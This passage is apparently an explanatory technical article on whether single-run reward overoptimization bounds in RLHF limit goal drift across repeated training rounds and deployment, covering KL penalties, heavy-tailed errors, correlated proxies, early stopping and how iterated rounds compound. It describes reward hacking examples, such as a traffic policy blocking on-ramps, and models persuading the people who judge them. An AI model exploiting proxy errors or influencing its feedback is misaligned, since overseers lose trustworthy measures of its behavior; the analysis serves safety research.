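# Do single-run reward overoptimization bounds limit goal drift over continued training and deployment?

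## What is a reward overoptimization bound, and what counts as one run?

Developers train most AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an answer, receives a score, and shifts toward answers that score higher. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what people want. If training optimizes the score hard enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called reward overoptimization. A reward overoptimization bound is a theorem that, under stated conditions, caps the loss of real quality from a single optimization or guarantees some gain.

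Real agents go through many optimizations and then work on long tasks, picking up new information as they go. Whether a bound on one optimization limits what happens later depends on what counts as one optimization.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do next. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible response to each prompt. Training changes the policy by changing the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network.

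Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the classic three-step recipe. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. A one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that annotators will prefer that response, and a three-point lead to 95%. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts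 the language model toward responses with high scores, using one score for each complete response.

That score is the proxy reward, and the objective it stands in for is the true reward. The two differ because the reward model learns from limited data and because annotators sometimes pick the answer that merely looks better.

### KL divergence and the penalty

The usual defense is to keep the new policy close to the one it started from, the reference policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a penalty on KL divergence as the most popular way to do this as of 2026. KL divergence is the expected log ratio of two policies' probabilities, with the average taken over responses that the new policy produces. Writing π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference:

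KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B. If the reference picks each half the time and the new policy picks A 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence is much larger when the new policy favors responses that were rare under the reference. If the reference gives a response one time in a thousand and the new policy gives it every time, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

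Training then maximizes expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the proxy reward, and β the penalty strength. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. The problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in an appendix. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of ln(π/π₀) − r/β. The reward term can go inside the logarithm as exp(r/β). Dividing by a normalizer Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one, leaves the KL divergence between π and a reweighted copy of the reference, minus ln Z(x), which does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is the reweighted reference itself:

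π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the two-response example, suppose A scores one point more than B. The optimal policy then picks A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

The same formula shows how a small scoring error grows. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by one point. At β = 1 the mistake multiplies that response's odds, against a correctly scored rival, by 2.7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. (A real network only approximates the exact solution, and training often stops well short of it.)

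### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true reward. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized policies against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

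The true reward rose with KL divergence, peaked, and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and b is unrelated to the penalty strength β. Under the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

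According to Gao and colleagues, the true reward falls instead of leveling off mainly because the optimized policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy score suggests. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy.

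Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced this pattern with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. More preference data raises the peak slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. The five-hundredfold increase raises this square-root term by only about 40%.

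KL divergence is also a rough measure. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach similar results, and a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behavior while adding little divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend heavily on training settings. Coste and colleagues could remove overoptimization with the penalty alone, but only at a strength that considerably reduced performance.

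A bound is a theorem that covers every case meeting its assumptions, whereas a fitted curve describes what happened in some experiments. Aouad and colleagues, for example, prove a bound in a simplified model where true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In this model, no policy within K nats of its reference can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. They also prove that optimization guarantees a gain of a similar order until the data runs out, if the comparisons, proxy and starting policy are suitably chosen.

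### One run and its fixed conditions

A "per-episode" bound on reward overoptimization applies to each optimization run separately. A run is one optimization of one policy against one fixed proxy reward, starting from one reference policy. The term is easy to misread because an episode in reinforcement learning is ordinarily one interaction from start to finish, such as a game or a conversation, and a single run can contain many thousands of those.

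A single run can be long. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained for 6,000 PPO steps per run. Within a run, PPO compares each update with a recent version of the policy, but this does not start a new run. A new run starts when developers replace the proxy or the reference and optimize again. In each round of iterated training, Wolf and colleagues used the latest policy to generate new response pairs, labeled them, trained a new reward model, and optimized again. The policy for the next round started from the supervised model, the previous policy, or a blend.

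A single-run bound holds six things fixed:

- The reference policy stays the same. A limit of 5 nats from the original supervised model is a different limit from 5 nats from last month's model.
- The proxy reward does not change while the policy trains against it.
- The proxy has some known accuracy near the reference. Annotators typically compared responses from the reference or something like it, so that is where the reward model has evidence to go on.
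- The prompts come from one distribution, and both the expected reward and the KL divergence are averages over it.
- The interaction has a set length. In the classic recipe this is one prompt, one response and one score, whereas Lambert lists agentic and multi-turn training as the trend of 2026.
- The policy after the run is the one that training produced. Nobody trains it further.

These conditions fail in five ordinary situations: developers run repeated rounds of training, the model influences the feedback that later trains it (for example, by persuading the people who judge it), someone fine-tunes the model again for another purpose, the model works on long tasks as an agent, or it adapts in context. In-context adaptation means that what the model has read, done or stored changes its behavior while its weights stay the same.

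| Condition | Repeated rounds | Influenced feedback | Later fine-tuning | Long tasks | In-context adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference policy | Broken if the reference moves | Holds | Usually broken | Holds | Holds |
| Same proxy reward | Broken | Broken once the altered labels train a new reward model | Broken | Holds | Holds |
| Proxy accurate near the reference | Needs a new check | Broken | Broken | Unknown for long transcripts | Unknown in new contexts |
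| Same prompts | Can hold | Can hold | Usually broken | Broken, since earlier actions shape later inputs | Broken |
| Same interaction length | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold | Broken | Often broken |
| Same policy after the run | Broken | Holds until the next round | Broken | Holds | Weights hold, behavior changes |

In the last column, an agent with fixed weights still has the same policy in the strict sense, because the same context still produces the same probabilities. But its context has changed. The theorem still holds for the prompts it covers, but the agent is now working on prompts it doesn't cover.

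Even the fitted curves need extra assumptions to cover more than one run. To apply their curves to several rounds, Gao and colleagues had to assume that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances d can be added across rounds. They left testing both assumptions to later work.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is a lasting departure of an agent's behavior from the objective it was trained or instructed to pursue. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it more narrowly as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instructed goal over time, and study it only while the agent is running. Because drift has to be lasting, it matters whether a measure still counts a lapse after the agent corrects it. Arike and colleagues added up an agent's investment choices in a simulated trading job, so an early lapse still counted later. Menon, Saebo and colleagues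 (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, scored the portfolio as it stood at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a drift score of zero.

Drift can occur in a model's weights or in its context. Drift in the weights comes from training and affects every later conversation. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked a similar change by asking models 550 value-laden questions at checkpoints throughout training. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. For one small Llama model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first tenth of that stage. Preference optimization afterwards usually changed answers less, although one method, SimPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. SimPO uses no reference policy, which may or may not explain the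 larger shift. Developers fine-tune a model to change its answers, so these shifts are goal drift only if they lead away from the objective the developers intended.

Drift in context does not change the model's weights, and starting a new conversation can remove it unless the agent has stored something that brings it back. *Drift No More* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the loss or corruption of information in a conversation from a deviation in values or intended behavior. It measures the first using KL divergence, with a different model, GPT-4.1, reading the same conversation as the reference, so its figures are not comparable with the KL divergence of a training run.

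When a condition in the table fails, the theorem stops applying, but that isn't evidence of harm, because the true reward may then fall, stay level or rise. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, every round replaced the proxy, so no bound for the first run covered the fourth. Yet overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, though a little remained at the end. The experiments used a small model and a simulated annotator, but they show that a bound can stop applying without overoptimization getting worse. Models can also drift while a bound still holds. Menon and colleagues did no training, so any bound established for their models' weights still held, yet several of the models drifted after taking over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

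## Which guarantees exist for a single run, and what does each hold fixed?

Four kinds of theorem bound the harm a single run can do as its policy moves away from a reference policy. All four rely on something known about the proxy reward near that reference policy, such as the size of its errors or its correlation with the true reward.

### A limit on how fast the error grows

A proxy's error on a response is the proxy reward minus the true reward. If every response to a prompt had the same error, it would make no difference to training, because it would raise every score equally. The trouble starts when training moves the policy toward responses with larger errors, because that part of the gain in proxy reward isn't real:

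gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward − rise in average error

So a cap on the rise in average error is also a guarantee about the true reward.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an inequality that supplies this cap. Mroueh states it for rewards, but the proof works for any function of the response, including the error. The condition is that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale s under the reference policy, which roughly means that large errors are as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Formally, for every number λ:

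E₀[exp(λ(e − ē))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

Here e is the error, E₀ is an average over the reference policy's responses, and ē is the average error there. The result is:

rise in average error ≤ s · √(2 · KL)

The proof takes a few lines. It starts from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function h whose averages are finite:

E[h] under the new policy ≤ KL + ln E₀[exp(h)]

In other words, a policy can make h large on average only by moving far from the reference, or if h was already large there some of the time. Setting h = λ(e − ē) and applying the sub-Gaussian condition gives:

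λ · (rise in average error) ≤ KL + λ²s²/2

Dividing by λ leaves KL/λ + λs²/2 on the right. This is smallest when λ = √(2 · KL)/s, where the two terms are equal and add up to s · √(2 · KL).

For example, with s = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, the average error can rise by at most 2 points. If the proxy reward rose by 3 points, the true reward rose by at least 1 point. Quadrupling the divergence to 32 nats doubles this limit to 4 points.

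The guarantee is conservative. In the earlier example of a proxy with independent normal noise, suppose the noise and the true reward each have a standard deviation of 1. At 2 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward raises it by 2.83 and the true reward by 1.41. The bound guarantees a true reward gain of only 0.83, because it allows for errors that line up with the optimization as badly as possible.

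Any quantity that stays within a fixed range is sub-Gaussian. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting bound on reward gains as R_max · √(KL/2). But most reward models have no built-in maximum, as Mroueh points out. For somewhat heavier tails, called sub-gamma, Mroueh proves a weaker bound that adds a term c · KL, where c is a constant that describes the tail. At large divergences this term dominates, and the bound grows in proportion to the divergence.

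None of this explains why the true reward eventually falls. To account for this, Mroueh also assumes that the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference. The upper bound on the gain in true reward is then a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL divergence, which matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

The scale s is specific to one proxy and one reference policy, so changing either requires a new value. It is hard to estimate because it depends on the size of the proxy's errors on responses that the reference policy almost never gives, and ordinary test accuracy hardly reflects those errors.

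### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when no finite s exists because the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples of heavy-tailed distributions.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. That policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but produces one kind of extremely overrated response slightly more often. For example, suppose the proxy's error, the amount by which it overrates a response, exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses.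 Raising their frequency to 1% increases the average error by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to once in 100,000 responses gives the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly, so the policy is about as good as the initial one despite an enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

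The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them. With a fixed penalty strength, the normalizer Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite, so there is no best policy, and some more extreme policy always scores higher. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence would then probably grow too, and that the true reward might rise. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target. Under a cap, a policy can make room for more extreme errors by exploiting them less often or by giving up quality elsewhere, and in their toy model giving up quality works better.

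Light tails help only if the errors are also independent of the true reward. Under independence, the factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. The true reward then gets exactly the boost it would have had from a perfect proxy, and if it has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. (This assumes tails light enough for the optimal policy to exist.)

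In practice, a proxy's errors are probably related to the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward, but is noisy for mediocre responses and exact for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then mostly finds mediocre responses that the proxy happened to overrate, so the true reward stays modest no matter how high the score threshold is. They think some form of dependence between error and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

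The evidence for light tails comes from tests of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, produced roughly normally distributed scores on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 chat, but its scores on 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret. Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the Llama average and was extremely unlikely under Llama. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results are reassuring about the models tested, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a later reward source could behave differently.

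Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but it also erases differences between extreme outcomes, which matter when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fall below the range.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a guarantee that only requires the proxy to be a good guide to ordinary behavior, even if it has huge errors in rare cases. The guarantee also covers tasks with many steps.

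In such tasks, an agent's reward depends on the situations it gets into as well as on what it does there. A policy's occupancy measure records both. It is the share of time the policy spends in each combination of state and action, usually with less weight on later steps:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The policy's normalized return is the average reward over its occupancy measure. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of prompts and responses.

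Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the state-action pairs visited by a base policy, which serves as the reference. In one of their examples, self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under human-like driving. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while everyone else waited.

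Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

A policy that drops half of the base policy's behavior and doubles the other half has a chi-squared divergence of 1.

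The proof uses the true reward Z and the proxy reward Z̃, both standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy μ₀. Under that policy, the leftover Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Moving to the new policy μ changes the leftover's mean by the sum of (Z̃ − rZ)(μ − μ₀). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the leftover's standard deviation, √(1 − r²), times √χ². The new policy's average of Z̃ is the proxy gain and its average of Z is the true gain, so rearranging gives the theorem.

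Take a run with a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 1. At r = 0.8, the guaranteed true gain is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. At r = 0.5 it is only 0.068, and at r = 0.4 it is slightly negative, so the policy may have become worse than the one it started from. (The factor 1/r might suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ².)

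Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten this result. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, find the worst one for a given policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. With true gain again in standard deviations, their guarantee is:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

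In the same example, this gives 0.458 at r = 0.8 and 0.073 at r = 0.5, but it is still negative at r = 0.4. Both guarantees change sign where the proxy gain divided by √χ² equals √(1 − r²), so the newer version doesn't extend the range of safe policies. It does guarantee a larger gain when both are positive.

The correlation needed depends heavily on how hard the run optimizes. This is easy to calculate for best-of-n sampling, because Mroueh gives upper bounds of ln n − (n − 1)/n on its KL divergence and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) on its chi-squared divergence. Both bounds are exact when no two responses tie. The table below assumes normally distributed proxy rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

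| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | KL bound guarantees a gain if s is below | Correlation bound guarantees a gain if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

As n grows, the requirement on the sub-Gaussian scale s hardly changes, while the requirement on the correlation r becomes nearly impossible to meet. A sub-Gaussian scale already limits errors on very rare responses, so selecting harder exposes few large errors. Correlation is an average over the base policy's behavior, so it can be high even when errors are enormous on the rare responses that heavy selection reaches. Developers can estimate correlation from ordinary samples if they can measure the true reward, but it only supports a guarantee for fairly mild optimization.

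The guarantee also requires the new policy to avoid anything the base policy never does, since the correlation provides no information about state-action pairs that the base policy never visits. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but the theorem doesn't certify an improvement for any policy. Maximizing the guaranteed gain is still safe. The base policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the policy that maximizes this gain can't be worse than the base policy.

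RLHF normally penalizes changes in action probabilities rather than changes in the occupancy measure. For single responses the two are equivalent. Over many steps, one slightly different choice can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities alone, there are environments where it does not guarantee an improvement.

The experiments fit the theory reasonably well. In a simulated insulin controller, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training without a penalty lowered it to −599.0. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 and the best chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In RLHF, the base policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty gave 9.16. Chi-squared scored 16.94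 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs.

These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers wouldn't know in practice, as Liu and colleagues point out. They chose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case reward. That avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the real correlation is as high as r. For RLHF they chose 0.4, which would cover best-of-3 but not best-of-4 under the table's assumptions. Their method achieved better worst-case rewards than the original one, though it trains for that directly.

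Liu and colleagues also found that the original method undertrains the neural network it uses to estimate the divergence. As a result, its policies still visited some state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, and the theorem doesn't apply to those pairs. Training the network more reduced the problem.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer could also stop training early without changing the training objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to derive a rule for when to stop.

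In an environment with finitely many states and actions, each policy's occupancy measure is a point in space, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a vector in the same space, and a policy's return is proportional to how far its point lies along that vector. Training on the proxy moves the policy's point in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, then along that side. The true reward usually rises at first, but it can start to fall when the point changes direction at a side.

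The rule requires a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of each reward that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means that both rewards rank all policies identically. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ. As long as that sum is under 90 degrees, the step must raise the true reward. This happens exactly when:

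(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) > sin θ · (length of the proxy vector)

The length of the proxy vector is the fastest rate at which any step could raise the proxy reward. So with θ = 30 degrees, training can continue while each step raises the proxy reward at more than half that rate. The threshold is 17% at 10 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the condition can't be loosened, because if a step falls short of the required rate, some true reward within the permitted angle gets worse. Corollary 1 covers a whole run. If the rate of gain keeps falling during training, as it does under steepest ascent, stopping just before the first step that falls short gives the best worst-case true reward on the path.

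This rule is closely related to the correlation guarantee. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, so √(1 − r²) becomes sin θ, and √χ² is a distance that gives extra weight to behavior the base policy rarely shows. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the final policy with the base, whereas Karwowski and colleagues check every step, so the Karwowski rule also prevents the true reward from rising and then partly falling back.

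The rule was tested in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. The tests varied the environment, the reward functions and the angle between proxy and true reward, producing 30,400 data points. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none when the rule was used with the correct angle.

But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any permitted true reward might fall, even though most permitted rewards, probably including the real one, would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

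If the assumed angle is too large, or the rate of gain doesn't fall steadily, the only harm is that the rule stops at a worse point than necessary. If the assumed angle is too small, the true reward can fall as much as it would with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward, and they briefly explore an algorithm that gathers more information about the reward during training. The rule also needs the occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments. Their tests did not include a language model.

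### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The guarantees so far take the proxy as given. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) start one step earlier, with a fixed dataset of comparisons between responses from the reference policy. They attribute overoptimization largely to existing algorithms using the data badly, rather than to the data containing too little information.

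The central quantity is the coverage coefficient of a policy, which is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself, and in general it is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. It controls how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy:

average size of the error under the new policy ≤ √coverage · typical error under the reference

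"Typical error" here means the root mean square error. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one response, which it overrates by one point and which the reference gives one time in a thousand. Its typical error under the reference is about 0.03. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, and multiplying the typical error by √1,000 gives the full one-point error.

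KL divergence grows much more slowly than the coverage coefficient as the response gets rarer. For the same policy it is 6.9 nats, and if the response were ten times rarer it would rise only to 9.2, while the coverage coefficient would rise to 10,000. The KL bound still works in this example, but only because it uses the sub-Gaussian scale of the error, s, which is about 0.27. A developer who knew only the typical error of 0.03 and used that instead would conclude that the average error could rise by at most about 0.12, when it actually rises by one point.

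This is why Huang and colleagues say that KL penalties are too weak. The standard remedy in offline learning (learning from a fixed dataset) is pessimism, which means marking down policies whose rewards are uncertain because the data barely cover them. A pessimistic algorithm needs enough data to cover only the policy it is trying to match, a condition called single-policy coverage. Without pessimism, the data may need to cover every policy the algorithm could choose, since a single badly covered policy with an inflated score can be chosen. Single-policy coverage also ensures that the result is never much worse than the reference policy.

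Penalizing chi-squared divergence is a simple way to be pessimistic, and Huang and colleagues build it into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · ln z as a response's reward, where z is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Chi-squared preference optimization, their method, uses β · (z + ln z) instead and clips extreme reward differences. For example, if the data favor one response over another by 5β and the other's probability stays the same, DPO makes the favored response 148 times as likely as before, while the new method makes it about 4.5 times as likely.

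With enough comparisons, the learned policy is guaranteed to come close to any target policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons needed grows with the target's coverage coefficient, so the policy can't be expected to learn excellent responses that the reference almost never gives. The theory also assumes that rewards are bounded and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't come from a single reward function, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

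### The conditions side by side

| Result | Reference | What must be known about the proxy | What ends the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL bound (Mroueh's inequality, applied to the error) | The policy from which KL is measured | The sub-Gaussian scale of its error under the reference | A new proxy or reference; heavy-tailed errors |
| Correlated-proxy bounds (Laidlaw and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | The base policy's occupancy measure | Its correlation with the true reward under the base policy | A new proxy, base policy or environment; behavior that the base policy never shows; an overestimated correlation |
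| Early stopping (Karwowski and colleagues) | Earlier policies in the same run | An upper limit on its angle to the true reward | A new proxy or environment; training past the stopping point; an angle limit that is too small |
| Chi-squared preference optimization (Huang and colleagues) | The policy that generated the compared responses | That the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that there are enough of them to cover the target policy | Different prompts; a poorly covered target; further training on another objective |

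## How far can a policy move when each round is anchored to the last one?

A single-run guarantee limits how far a policy can move from one reference policy. Developers often use the newly trained policy as the reference for the next round, so the guarantee then limits only the change made in the latest round. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, and the KL divergence from the original policy can be much larger than the sum of the divergences from each round.

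### How rounds accumulate

The exact solution for one run multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this solution is unique when rewards are bounded, and that it gives only responses that the reference can give.

Suppose developers reset the reference to the latest policy before every round, and each round finds the exact solution. Write π₀ for the first policy, πₜ for the policy after round t, and rₜ for that round's proxy reward. The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Then:

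π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

After T rounds:

π_T ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β)

The policies in between cancel out, leaving only the first policy and the sum of the rewards. If the proxy never changes, that sum is T · r, and the result is the policy a single run would produce with a penalty strength of β/T. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) states the same equivalence.

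Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as a single, much less constrained run at β = 0.1. In the earlier example, where a reward model overrated a response by one point, each round at β = 1 multiplies the odds of that response by about 2.7, and ten rounds multiply them by about 22,000.

If the proxy changes between rounds, T rounds are equivalent to one run on the average of the T proxies with penalty β/T. Independent errors partly cancel in that average, but an error that every reward model shares doesn't. For example, if all of them overrate long answers, that preference builds up in proportion to the number of rounds.

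Nothing builds up with a fixed anchor. Each round's solution is π₀ · exp(rₜ/β), rescaled, which depends only on the latest proxy. (The weights from which training starts are a separate choice, and with exact optimization they make no difference to the result.)

### Why the divergences don't add up

Limiting each round to 0.1 nats of KL divergence from the last does not guarantee that ten rounds stay within 1 nat of the starting policy. The guarantee would hold if KL divergence obeyed the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with coins to show that it doesn't.

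In the paper's example, a trusted coin never lands heads, while a base coin and a proposed coin each land heads with probability ε/2, where ε is as small as you like. The proposed coin has zero divergence from the base coin, and the trusted coin's divergence from the base coin is less than ε. Yet the proposed coin's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite, because the proposed coin sometimes lands heads and the trusted coin never does.

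Cohen and colleagues consider a base model that imitates trusted people, so one of their two small divergences is measured from the trusted policy to the base. In a series of training rounds, every divergence is measured from a newer policy to an older one. The triangle inequality fails in this case too. Suppose one coin lands heads once in a trillion tosses, a second once in a thousand, and a third once in ten. The second coin is 0.02 nats from the first and the third is 0.37 nats from the second, but the third is 2.44 nats from the first, about six times the sum of the two steps. For other probabilities, the divergence from the third coin to the first can be arbitrarily large while both steps stay small.

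The reason is visible in an exact formula for two rounds:

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + E₂[ln(π₁/π₀)]

Here E₂ is an average over the responses of π₂. The last term would be the first round's KL divergence if the average were over the responses of π₁, but the second round has changed which responses are common. With exact solutions, ln(π₁/π₀) is r₁/β minus a number that is the same for every response to a prompt, so the formula becomes:

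KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (gain in r₁ during round 2)/β

The two rounds' divergences add up to the total divergence from the starting policy only if the second round leaves the average of the first round's proxy reward unchanged. The total is smaller than their sum if the second round partly undoes the first, and larger if both rounds push in the same direction. Training repeatedly on the same proxy always pushes in the same direction, so the total divergence initially grows with the square of the number of rounds.

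### What does add up

For any response, the change in log probability over several rounds is the sum of the changes in each round. So if no round changes any response's log probability by more than c, T rounds can't change it by more than T · c. The KL divergence is an average of these changes, so it can't exceed T · c either.

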